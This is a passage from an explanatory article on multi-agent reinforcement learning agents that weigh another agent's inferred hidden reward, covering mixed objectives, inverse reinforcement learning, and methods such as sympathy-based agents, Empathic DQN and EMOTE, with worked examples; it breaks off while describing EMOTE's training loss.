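# Agents that optimise other agents' hidden rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

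## What does it mean to optimise another agent's hidden reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. When several agents share an environment, each usually pursues only its own reward. Some researchers instead build agents that maximise a mixture of their own reward and another agent's. Such an agent cannot observe the other agent's reward, so it must infer it from the other agent's behaviour. For example, a driverless car might slow down to let a car of another make merge. The first car loses a second or two, and it can judge whether slowing down helps only from the other car's movements.

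### Basic terms

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be negative. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, or episode. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1.

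A value function V(s) gives the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. A Q-function Q(s, a) gives the return it can expect after taking action a in that state. V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. These functions matter here because the drawbacks of helping tend to come immediately and the benefits later, so an action with a negative reward can still have a high Q-value.

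With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, a multi-step game in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the standard form, in which each agent has its own reward function and independently learns a policy to maximise its discounted return. An agent that does only this is a self-interested learner. The collective return is the sum of all agents' own rewards over an episode.

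Self-interested learning works poorly in social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so. In Clean Up, a common test game of this kind, agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, but cleaning the river earns no points, so each agent does best by eating while someone else cleans.

Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, usually assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally.

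### The mixed objective

Let r_own be the reward that an agent receives from the environment for itself, before any concern for others enters. The other agent has an own reward too, which is hidden from the first agent. The first agent's estimate of it is the inferred reward, r̂_other. The mixed objective adds the two:

r_own + λ · r̂_other

The weight λ is how much one unit of the other's reward counts against one unit of one's own. Many researchers prefer two weights that sum to one:

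(1 − w) · r_own + w · r̂_other

The objectives r_own + λ · r̂_other and (1 − w) · r_own + w · r̂_other differ only in scale when λ = w/(1 − w), or equivalently w = λ/(1 + λ). Dividing the second by (1 − w), which is positive for any w below 1, gives r_own + [w/(1 − w)] · r̂_other, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

| Attitude | λ | w |
|---|---|---|
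| Hostile (the other's gain counts as a loss) | below 0 | outside the range 0 to 1 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Other's reward counts half | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Equal concern | 1 | 1/2 |
| Altruistic (own reward counts for nothing) | no finite value | 1 |

The two scales are easy to confuse. A weight of 0.5 means equal concern for both agents if it is w, but only half as much concern for the other as for oneself if it is λ. The share w is also poorly suited to representing hostility. At λ = −1, the two weights are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so no value of w can represent this case.

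Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the λ form and mark the points −1, 0 and 1 on what they call the altruism scale, an idea they take from psychology. Their version adds λ times the average of the other agents' rewards. This is the same as the λ form for two agents, but in a group of five, λ = 1 gives each of the four other agents a weight of only a quarter. They also show that purely competitive and fully cooperative games are special cases. In a group of n agents, the game is purely competitive if every agent has λ = −1, because their effective rewards always sum to zero, and fully cooperative if every agent has λ = n − 1, because they all maximise the same total.

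### A door that costs 1 and pays 10

Suppose agent A can open a door for agent B, which gives A a reward of −1 and B a reward of 10. If A maximises only its own reward, it leaves the door shut, since −1 is worse than 0. If A instead maximises its own reward plus λ times its estimate of B's, and that estimate is correct, opening the door is worth −1 + 10λ to A, which is positive when λ exceeds 0.1. If the weights are 1 − w on A's reward and w on B's, A opens the door when w exceeds 1/11. A small weight on B's reward is enough because B gains ten times what A loses.

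However, A uses the estimate r̂_other rather than B's actual gain, so A opens the door when λ · r̂_other exceeds 1. The following cases keep B's true gain at 10 and vary only the estimate.

| A's estimate of B's gain | A opens the door when |
|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | λ is above 0.1 |
| 5 | λ is above 0.2 |
| 0.5 | λ is above 2 |
| −10 (wrong sign) | λ is below −0.1 |

An estimate of B's gain that is too small has the same effect as a lack of concern for B. If A puts the gain at 0.5, it leaves the door shut even when it weighs both agents' rewards equally, and the pair forgo a net gain of 9. A purely altruistic agent (w = 1) would still open the door, because it ignores its own loss and acts on any positive estimate. But it would also give up 1 for B to gain 0.01.

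A wrong sign is worse, because increasing λ can't compensate for it. If the estimate is −10 instead of +10, every agent with positive λ keeps the door shut, and a larger λ strengthens that preference. Only a hostile agent would open it, helping B by mistake. In the reverse case, opening the door reduces B's reward by 10 but A estimates +10. If A weighs B's reward equally with its own, it gives up 1 to inflict a loss of 10, and their combined reward is 11 lower than if A had been selfish.

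The figure of 0.1 also depends on A's and B's rewards being in comparable units. If A's estimate of B's reward has the right sign but is ten times too large, A behaves exactly as if λ had been multiplied by ten. A weight on another agent's reward therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of that reward.

A test game called Escape Room is much the same example with more agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes a version in which each agent chooses at every step to stay, pull a lever or stand at a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1. If at least half the agents pull in the same step, the door opens and each agent standing there earns 10. With five agents, the best result is three at the lever and two at the door, for a collective return of 20 − 3 = 17. Self-interested learners earn 0 because pulling the lever only benefits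 other agents. The group version is more complicated than the two-agent case because an agent that pulls alone loses 1 and helps nobody, so the benefit it should expect to confer depends on what the others are about to do. How much weight agents must give to others' rewards to produce cooperation varies with the game's rules and size.

### Team rewards and self-serving inference

Two other arrangements can produce behaviour that looks just like A opening the door for B.

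With a shared team reward, the environment gives every agent the same reward, so each benefits directly from a partner's success without putting weight on anyone else's reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that a game also becomes fully cooperative when all agents have enough concern for each other, but this equivalence applies only to the resulting incentives. A team reward still needs a designer who can measure every agent's results and base the shared reward on the total. A mixed objective belongs to a single agent, which can have λ = 1 while its neighbour has λ = 0.

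In the other arrangement, an agent infers another agent's goal purely for its own benefit. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) designed one such method, Self Other-Modeling, in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has one neural network that takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. To infer the other player's goal, the agent runs the same network from that player's position and adjusts the goal estimate until the network assigns high probability to the action the player took. It repeats this adjustment at every step. The agent uses the estimate to make its next decision, but the network learns only from the agent's own reward.

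Whether the agent uses its estimate to help the other player or to beat it depends on how the game assigns rewards. In the Coin game, two players collect coins of three colours, and each has a colour that the other cannot see. Both receive the same reward, which rises with the number of coins collected in either player's colour and falls with the number in the leftover colour. Agents with Self Other-Modeling learned to pick up clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the leftover colour. Three comparison methods, none of which estimated the partner's goal explicitly, picked up about as many of one as of the other. In the Recipe game, ingredients are so scarce that only one player can finish. Agents with Self Other-Modeling won roughly 75 to 80% of these games against the comparison methods, so they used what they learned about the other player's goal to beat it. Across the games,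 the agents settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes.

The most instructive case is the Door game. Five goals lie behind five doors, and each door stays open only while an agent sits on its switch at the far side of the room. A successful agent will abandon its own goal, work out which door its partner is heading for, and sit on the right switch. Although this helps its partner, the agent is acting for its own reward, since both players receive 3 points when either of them reaches a goal. Without that shared reward, it would have no reason to stay on the switch, however accurately it had read its partner, because its λ is 0. An agent with a mixed objective would stay if the inferred benefit to its partner, multiplied by λ, exceeded what it lost by staying.

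Goal inference and concern for others are separate, so an agent can have either without the other. As Villin and Dimitrakakis note, the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate, and telling these motives apart is a difficult inference problem in its own right for an observer.

### Why the reward is hidden

In a simulation, each agent can be given the others' rewards, and much of the work on cooperation in social dilemmas does this. Mohamed and colleagues object that these rewards are rarely available outside simulation. People do not see how rewarding an experience is for somebody else, and manufacturers of autonomous vehicles have no reason to report their cars' objectives to one another. Success with access to the others' rewards therefore doesn't show that agents could learn to cooperate without it. An agent can often observe what the others do and what happens to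 them, and any estimate of their rewards has to start from those observations.

Models differ in who has to infer the reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents in a group already know one another's rewards, as close acquaintances might, and that only an outside observer has to infer them. An agent that acts on an inferred reward has a harder task than the observer, because its mistakes affect the agent it is trying to help.

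### Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy

The mixed objective is much older than reinforcement learning. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) considered two people bargaining over a contract, one with utility P and the other with utility Π. He suggested in a footnote that if the first has some sympathy with the second, then in a calm moment the first will maximise P + λΠ, where λ is "a coefficient of effective sympathy". This is the same objective as the one above. Two purely self-interested bargainers can settle on any of a range of contracts. Edgeworth argued that this range narrows as their sympathy grows, until only the contract with the greatest total utility remains. He thought most people were between egoism and utilitarianism, so that a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and he expected the fraction to shrink with social distance.

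Edgeworth also saw the problem of the hidden reward. He considered the objection that we know our own pleasures from consciousness, while those of others are "only inferred". He replied that a larger number of measurements can make up for their lower accuracy, just as many readings from a poor instrument can match a few from a good one. This works for random error but not for a bias in the instrument, and Edgeworth's own work contains such a bias. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) shows that he multiplied each being's pleasure by a "capacity for pleasure" that depended on its supposed evolutionary rank, and that he applied this ranking to human races, sexes and classes, as well as to a gorilla. The multiplier is part of the estimate of what the other gains and is separate from λ, so a person with Edgeworth's views could be full of sympathy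 for a pauper and still systematically underestimate what the pauper gains from an open door.

### Helping and hindering as weighted rewards

The cognitive scientists Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), put the same idea into the machinery of multi-step decisions. They wanted to explain how people who watch two shapes move about on a screen can tell almost at once that one is helping the other. In their model the helper's reward is

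ρ · (expected reward of the other agent) − (cost of the helper's own action)

The expectation comes from the helper's model of how the other agent plans. If the helper's own reward consists only of its action costs, ρ equals λ. The agent is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if ρ is negative. An observer inverts the model to estimate, from both agents' movements, the small agent's goal and whether the large agent is helping or hindering it.

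The researchers showed 20 adults short animations of a large and a small agent in a maze that contained a flower, a tree and sometimes a movable boulder. They used 24 scenarios, each cut off at four different points. After each clip, the participants judged whether the large agent was heading for the flower, heading for the tree, helping or hindering. The model's probabilities correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.66 for a rival model that relied on visual cues, such as distances and how they changed. Both models were equally good at detecting that the large agent had some social goal. The cue-based model failed mostly at telling help from hindrance, which means it could not recover the sign of ρ. Pushing, blocking and stepping aside can each help or hinder, depending on where the other agent is trying to go.

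The model's inferences differed from people's judgements in one scenario. The small agent is almost at the flower when the large one comes up from below, pushes it one step closer and then leaves for the tree. People saw this as strong evidence of helping. The model did not infer helping, because the small agent was about to arrive anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort of moving. The model's helper also acts only if the other agent has some chance of obtaining a worthwhile reward, whereas people often help with goals that they think are very unlikely to succeed. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a helper's utility might have to depend on the other agent's value function as well as on its reward.

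## How does an agent learn another's reward by watching it, and act on it?

The observer in Ullman and colleagues' model only judged whether one agent was helping another. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) built an agent that also acts on what it infers. It estimates another agent's reward function from that agent's actions, then learns a policy from a weighted sum of this estimate and its own reward. The weight on the other agent's reward varies with the situation.

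Two agents share a grid and take turns to move. One, the learner, observes both agents' actions but only its own rewards. The other follows a fixed policy. Senadeera and colleagues assume that every reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features of what has just happened, such as whether an agent ate a pellet or a door opened. Both agents have the same list of features and the learner knows its own weights, so it only has to find the other agent's weights.

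### From actions to rewards

The learner uses cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning, which replaces the search for a reward function with two ordinary prediction problems (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013, *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*).

The method starts by learning to predict the other agent's actions. A neural network gives each action a score Q̂(s, a), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

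P(a | s) = e^Q̂(s, a) / Σ e^Q̂(s, a′)

The sum runs over all actions available in state s. Training raises the probability of the actions the other agent took, so actions it often chooses get high scores. The method then treats these scores as the other agent's Q-function.

If they are a Q-function, they must satisfy the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

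r = Q̂(s, a) − γ · max Q̂(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state at the other agent's next turn. Each observed move yields one such number, and a regression finds the feature weights that best fit these numbers.

Suppose the other agent can go left or right, and the network scores left at 2 and right at 0. It then predicts left with probability 0.88. If the best score in the next state is 3 and γ is 0.9, the implied reward for going left is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7. But a network that scored left at 7 and right at 5 would make the same prediction, and the implied reward would be 4.3. An observer can't tell which is right from the other agent's choices in this state. The regression narrows the possibilities, since one set of weights has to fit every move, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Klein and colleagues show that the observed behaviour is nearly optimal for the reward function their method returns.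 This is weaker than showing that the method returns the true reward function, which can't be guaranteed from behaviour alone.

Klein and colleagues' method is faster than many forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which guess a reward function, work out the best policy for it, compare that policy with the observed behaviour and start again. Their method avoids solving the decision problem repeatedly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which describes another design for altruistic agents, rejects inverse reinforcement learning as too complex and slow for estimating others' rewards, but that objection applies less to Klein and colleagues' method. The more recent *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* takes a similar approach to theirs. The sympathy-based agent still needs a lot of computation because it trains four networks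 at once.

The inferred weights have no natural scale, so the learner multiplies them by a factor L that makes their absolute values sum to the same total as its own. In the Pacman game described below, the learner's weights are 10, 100, 50, −500 and −1, so L scales the ghost's inferred weights to an absolute total of 661. This scaling is a convention and doesn't measure how much the ghost gains or loses. If a designer doubled Pacman's penalty for dying, the total would rise to 1,161 and each of the ghost's weights would grow by about three quarters, although the ghost hadn't changed. Senadeera and colleagues chose this scaling for simplicity and note that more sophisticated ones exist.

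### A weight that depends on the situation

The learner trains two Q-functions side by side on the same experience. Q_selfish comes from its own reward alone. Q_symp comes from the mixed objective

β · r_own + (1 − β) · L · r̂_other

Because β is the weight on the learner's own reward, the share on the other is w = 1 − β. Apart from random exploration, the learner always takes the action with the highest Q_symp. It uses Q_selfish only to help set β:

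β = sigmoid(c · ρ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

The designer chooses c, and ρ measures how much better off the other agent is than the learner after the learner's move. To compute ρ, the learner subtracts the highest value in Q_selfish from the highest value in Q̂ for the new state. It then divides by the largest absolute gap among all the states it could have moved to instead. A separate network predicts those states. The division should keep ρ between −1 and 1.

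In terms of λ, the formula is simply λ = e^(−cρ). At c = 1 it gives the following weights.

| After the learner's move | ρ | β | w | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner is much better off | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Both are equally well off | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The other is much better off | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Senadeera and colleagues wanted to stop the learner from being too generous when an action would greatly benefit the other agent but badly harm the learner, such as letting a predator eat it. The formula reduces this generosity, but λ never reaches zero, so the learner always gives some weight to the predator's meal. The weight also depends on which agent is better off, not on how much good the learner could do, so the same large gain counts for less when the other agent is already doing well than when it is doing badly.

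The formula has a weakness in how it measures who is better off. The factor L rescales the rewards, but ρ compares Q̂ directly with Q_selfish. As the left-or-right example showed, adding 5 to every score in a state doesn't change the predicted actions, but it does change ρ and therefore how sympathetic the learner is. Senadeera and colleagues assume that the two agents' rewards are in a comparable range.

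### Pacman and the ghost

In the first set of experiments, the learner is Pacman and the other agent is a ghost that chases it 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise. Pacman wins by eating all the pellets in the maze. Eating a power pellet temporarily lets Pacman harm the ghost. Doing so sends the ghost back to its starting point and earns Pacman 50 points, so a purely self-interested Pacman has a reason to hunt it. Senadeera and colleagues used mazes of three sizes and compared the sympathetic Pacman with a selfish one (w = 0), an altruistic one (w = 1) and several with constant weights in between.

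With c = 1, the sympathetic Pacman won a high proportion of games in all three mazes and harmed the ghost less often than the selfish one. Some constant weights also produced many wins and little harm, but others produced too few wins or too much harm. The formula is therefore useful mainly because the designer doesn't have to find a good constant first.

Senadeera and colleagues also reported the average β for important events near the end of training in the smallest maze. The formula's limits for each value of c are shown for comparison.

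| c | Range the formula allows | β when Pacman harms the ghost | β when the ghost kills Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

As intended, Pacman gives most weight to the ghost when it is about to harm the ghost, and most weight to itself when it is about to die. But a β of 0.86 at c = 1 requires a ρ of about 1.8, which is impossible if ρ stays below 1. If the prediction network were accurate, the state that Pacman actually reached would be among the predicted ones, and its gap could not exceed the largest predicted gap. The normalisation must therefore have failed for fatal moves, and it also failed at c = 0.5 and c = 3. Senadeera and colleagues say that ρ stays in range only if the network is well trained, and they report that their agent tolerates some error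 in it. Here the error was fairly harmless because it made Pacman protect itself more, but an error in the other direction would have made it protect itself too little.

### Why did the sympathetic Pacman win more often?

The sympathetic Pacman won more games and earned more reward than the selfish one, even though the selfish Pacman trained only on that reward. A selfish agent that had found its best policy could not earn less than any other agent in the same game. So the selfish Pacman had failed to learn its own task well, and the result doesn't show that sympathy improves performance in general.

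Senadeera and colleagues speculate that the sympathetic policy is simpler to learn. A sympathetic Pacman can avoid the ghost all the time, whereas a selfish one has to flee or attack depending on whether a power pellet is active. This seems plausible, but the inferred rewards suggest another explanation.

| Event | Pacman's own reward | Ghost's inferred reward, smallest maze | Ghost's inferred reward, middle maze |
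|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman eats a pellet | 10 | −29 | −17 |
| Pacman wins | 100 | −14 | −17 |
| Pacman harms the ghost | 50 | −290 | −150 |
| The ghost kills Pacman | −500 | 28 | 75 |
| A step passes | −1 | −257 | −224 |

The method got the most important signs right, inferring that the ghost is averse to harm and in favour of killing Pacman. However, it also gave the ghost a very large penalty for each step. Pacman's own time penalty applies only when nothing else happens. If the ghost's step penalty works the same way, then in the smallest maze the ghost's inferred reward is 228 higher when Pacman eats a pellet than when Pacman merely moves. A sympathetic Pacman that weights its own reward and the ghost's equally would then gain about 120 points more from eating a pellet than from an empty move, compared with 11 for the selfish Pacman. The ghost doesn't actually care whether Pacman eats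 pellets, but this inference error would push Pacman to clear the maze, which is how it wins. Training another sympathetic Pacman with the step weight set to zero would show whether the error matters.

The same arithmetic better supports changing the weight with the situation. Harming the ghost reduces its reward by only 33 more than an ordinary step does, while Pacman gains 51. At equal weights, Pacman would still come out 9 points ahead by attacking, but at the reported β of 0.27 it would lose about 10. This fits the finding that c made little difference to Pacman's behaviour except at c = 0, where the weights are always equal.

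### The closed door

The other experiments resemble the example where opening the door loses 1 and gains 10. Each agent collects pellets of its own colour. The learner earns 10 for each of its pellets and 5 for finishing, and loses 1 for each move. Only the learner can open the door, which loses it another 1, and it needs nothing from the other side. In one layout, the other agent starts behind the door and can't reach any of its pellets. In the second, only one of its pellets is out of reach.

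Selfish learners had no incentive to open the door. The sympathetic learner opened it in both layouts and still finished its own task, though it opened the door somewhat less often when only one pellet was at stake. Some learners with constant weights opened the door more often but completed their own task less often.

When the other agent started behind the door, the inferred reward was 10.8 for opening the door and 1.2 for eating one of its pellets. The other agent's task is to eat pellets, so the reward inferred for the door wrongly included the value of the pellets that opening it let the other agent reach. This mistake helped the learner, because the benefit came as soon as it opened the door. With the reported β of 0.29, opening the door was worth −0.29 + 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.4. It would have been worthwhile even with a constant w of 1/11.

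With only one pellet behind the door, the inferred reward was 3.2 for a pellet and −2.3 for an open door. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the door-opening to the pellet's positive weight. That weight can't fully explain it, because the −2.3 recurs on every turn that the door stays open, and the total soon exceeds the gain from one extra pellet.

Raising c made the learner open the door more often but finish its own task less often. In the layout with one pellet behind the door, this is partly because of another doubtful inference, that the other agent receives a reward of −3.3 whenever the learner eats one of its own pellets. The learner's own reward for the pellet is 10, so eating it remains worthwhile on balance until w exceeds 0.75, or λ exceeds about 3. Beyond that point, the learner gives up its own food even though the other agent has shown no sign of minding. A high c allows such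 weights, and at c = 5 the average β was as low as 0.01 for some events. Senadeera and colleagues recommend c = 1 as a rule of thumb. Someone therefore still has to choose c, although in Pacman at least the choice mattered little.

### When the designer sets the weights

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, leave both the weights and the knowledge of others' rewards to the designer. Their agent receives a list of reward functions that the other agent might have, with a probability for each. It maximises

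α₁ · r_own + α₂ · (the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities)

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ stay constant throughout. With α₁ = 1, as in their experiments, α₂ is the same as λ.

In the main test with two agents acting at the same time, each must collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a factory and leave, but there is only one key. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the second agent receives −100 if it can't finish. The second agent follows a fixed plan, and only the first learns.

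| λ | What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the returns. Giving back the key lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile when λ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first's return by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it requires a λ above 1. A tiny amount of concern therefore produces almost all of the collective benefit, and increasing λ beyond 1 only makes the first agent wait instead of the second.

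Too much concern can also reduce total reward. In a variant where the second agent starts after the first has left, the first can carry extra wood to the factory, which lowers its own reward by 12. At high values of λ it did so, even though the second agent could have fetched the wood itself and lost no more than 12. An agent with λ above 1 will accept a loss larger than the gain it produces. It may also harm third parties. In another example, an agent that put a weight of 10 on a neighbour's dislike of trespassers built a fence around the neighbour's garden. This lowered the builder's own reward by 50 and forced a third agent, whose reward the builder weighed equally with its own, to take a longer path.

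For the published version of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) added a test of what happens when an agent is wrong about whom it is helping. They compared their considerate agent with one that prepares a shared kitchen as if it would be the next user. After cooking with peanuts, that second agent did a quick clean, which would have been enough for its own needs, but the next cook had an allergy and couldn't use the kitchen. The considerate agent knew about the allergy and took one more step to disinfect, which was easily worth it with λ = 1. In a similar scenario, the agent that planned for itself was tall and might leave the salt on the top shelf, where the next, shorter cook needed longer to get it.

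In most of these experiments the agent was certain of the other's value function, and correct, so the results show how it behaves with different weights when its information is good. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate distribution could lead the agent to neglect or harm others, and in the 2021 version they say they have not addressed where a realistic distribution would come from. Senadeera and colleagues provide a source, but the odd weights for passing steps and for the learner's own pellets show the drawbacks of relying on it.

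### When the other agent is learning too

The sympathy-based agent has been shown to work with one other agent, a small set of possible actions and a shared list of reward features. The shared list is a considerable restriction, because if the ghost valued a corner of the maze for its own sake, the learner would have no feature for this and have to explain the ghost's visits in terms of pellets, steps and kills. EMOTE, a later method that relies on the learner's own value function instead, has been compared with this agent.

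A more basic limit is that the ghost's policy never changes, so every move is evidence about the same set of weights. An agent that is still learning makes many moves that don't serve its reward, and a method that assumes competent behaviour will wrongly treat them as preferences. If both agents are learning about each other, each one's behaviour depends on what it currently believes about the other. Villin and Dimitrakakis give this as their reason for assuming that the agents in a group already know one another's rewards.

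An observer can infer an agent's reward from how its policy changes as it learns. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, study an agent whose learning rule shifts its policy towards an action in proportion to the reward that followed. An observer who knows the policy before and after such a shift can work out the reward. The observer can't see the policy directly, so it estimates the policy from bundles of consecutive episodes. Larger bundles contain more data but mix more versions of the changing policy. The method worked on simple motion-planning problems, but the agent's learning rate must be small, and the observer must know both that rate and the learning rule.

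*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that doesn't know the learner's learning rule, only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks towards zero. The observer can easily find the learner's best action. In a setting with a single state, it can assume that the learner's latest action is the best one, and its total loss will be at most 1 more than the learner's own. But it can't in general learn the size of the rewards, because for any method it uses, there is some learner of this kind for which its error never shrinks to zero. This is a problem for a mixed objective. In the door example, A could discover that B prefers the door open but not whether B gains 10 or 0.01, and A needs that number to decide whether to give up 1.

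An observer can infer a learner's rewards better if the learner keeps making mistakes, provided that it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. How often it chooses each action then indicates how much that action is worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards from these frequencies if it knows how noisy the choices are and the sum of the rewards. Their observer never affects the learner.

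In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang (2025) study two agents that infer each other's objectives while they interact. They point out that each can misjudge the other if it assumes that the other already knows its objective. Suppose two cars approach a crossing. Car A is cautious, but car B doesn't know this and slows down in case A is aggressive. If A assumes that B knows it is cautious, A will conclude that B is extremely timid and may decide to go first. If B makes the same mistake about A, both could go and collide.

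Their algorithm, N-PACE, corrects this by having each agent estimate both the other agent's objective and what that agent currently believes the first agent's objective is. The first agent uses the second estimate to interpret the other's actions. An agent can also add a penalty to its own objective for being misunderstood, so that it moves in ways that make its intentions clear. The method requires each agent to know how the other learns and the general form of the other's objective. The two should also start from the same initial estimates, which Soltanian and Zhang suggest is reasonable for machines designed to coordinate.

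Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, relax a different assumption, that the two agents have identical or exactly opposite rewards. Most earlier work on inferring rewards during interaction required this. Their method allows any relationship between the rewards, as with a driver and a pedestrian who want to reach different places without colliding. The learner repeatedly interacts with the other agent, finds the reward function that best explains what that agent did, and then adjusts its own behaviour. The other agent has nothing to learn, because it is an expert that acts on its true reward.

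In both N-PACE and Mao and colleagues' method, each agent infers the other's objective only to better achieve its own, so λ is 0, as it was for the agents with Self Other-Modeling. Adding a weighted inferred reward would be easy to write down, but an agent that changed its behaviour to help the other would also change the other's behaviour, which is the evidence for its next estimate.

Mohamed and colleagues study agents that care about one another and all learn at once, without access to the others' rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what happens to the others, so it doesn't have to infer their rewards from their behaviour. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a future agent could start from this model and use inverse reinforcement learning to correct it where it doesn't fit the others' behaviour.

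## Can an agent use its own reward to judge how others are doing?

A learner watching another agent can often tell which outcome that agent prefers, but not how much the agent gains from it. The only rewards whose size the learner knows are its own. If it loses 50 reward when it falls, it can guess that another agent would lose about 50 too, even if it has never seen another agent fall. Similarly, the agents built by Raileanu and colleagues inferred the other player's goal by running their own policy from that player's position. Three later designs use the learner's own values or rewards to estimate how well another agent is doing, but they differ in how similar they assume the two agents are.

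### Swapping places with a cat

The simplest design is Empathic DQN, from Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns a Q-function from experience. The agent trains one such network, Q, on its own reward. After each move, it also constructs an imaginary state s′_swap in which it and the other agent have exchanged positions, and looks up how much its own Q-function values that state. A second network, Q_emp, learns to predict a weighted sum:

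β · [r_own + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s′_swap, a′)

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q_emp. Bussmann and colleagues call β "selfishness". It is the weight on the agent's own value, so w = 1 − β and λ = (1 − β)/β.

Using the second term means assuming that the other agent likes what the learner likes and would act as the learner would in its position. Both maximums come from the selfish network, so the sum counts an action's effect on the other agent's position only one step ahead and treats the learner as selfish afterwards. An agent like this can learn not to step on a cat, but it has little reason to cross a room to open a door for one, because only the last step makes the cat better off.

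Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 for each step it survives, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the room. Robots with lower β harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for less time. The cat is the only danger in the room, so harming it makes the robot safe. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive while leaving the cat alone.

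This example shows an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning. A cat that moves at random reveals nothing about its preferences, and a method that relied on its behaviour would infer that the cat doesn't mind being harmed. The robot knows from its own collisions that being harmed is bad, so it needs no evidence from the cat.

In the second world, a robot and a randomly moving human can collect nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. The batteries are worth 5.4 if the robot takes all nine, but 7.4 in total if they are split five and four. The rewards were most equal at β = 0.5 (λ = 1). A fully selfish robot hoarded the batteries, and a robot with β = 0.25 (λ = 3) took fewer than the human did.

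In both worlds, the programmers wrote the code that swaps the two agents. It works even when the other agent is outside the robot's field of view, so the robot gets information that a real one wouldn't have. Bussmann and colleagues also note that some rewards shouldn't be projected onto others. A robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not enjoy this. Physical harm is bad for most kinds of agent, while two people can disagree about whether the same food is delicious or disgusting. They describe their method as a version of the golden rule, and note that treating others as *they* would like to be treated requires learning what those others like. They suggest, among other things, letting the other agent signal whenever it receives a large negative reward.

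### Imagining liquorice as chocolate

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, who developed the sympathy-based agent, later developed a method that allows for different tastes (2024). *EMOTE* gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate.

EMOTE uses a neural network called the Imagination Network to turn the state that the other agent sees, s_other, into an "empathetic state", s_e, in which the learner would do what the other agent did. The learner then applies its own Q-function to s_e and treats the result as the other agent's value.

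In an example from an earlier version of the paper by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023), the learner wants green pellets and the other agent wants red ones. A red pellet is to the left and a green one is below. The other agent goes left, whereas the learner would go down. If the Imagination Network swaps the colours, the learner would go left too, and it values that move as highly as going towards a green pellet.

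Training minimises a loss with two parts:

(1 − δ) · (error in predicting the other's action from Q(s_e, a)) + δ · (difference between s_e and s_other)

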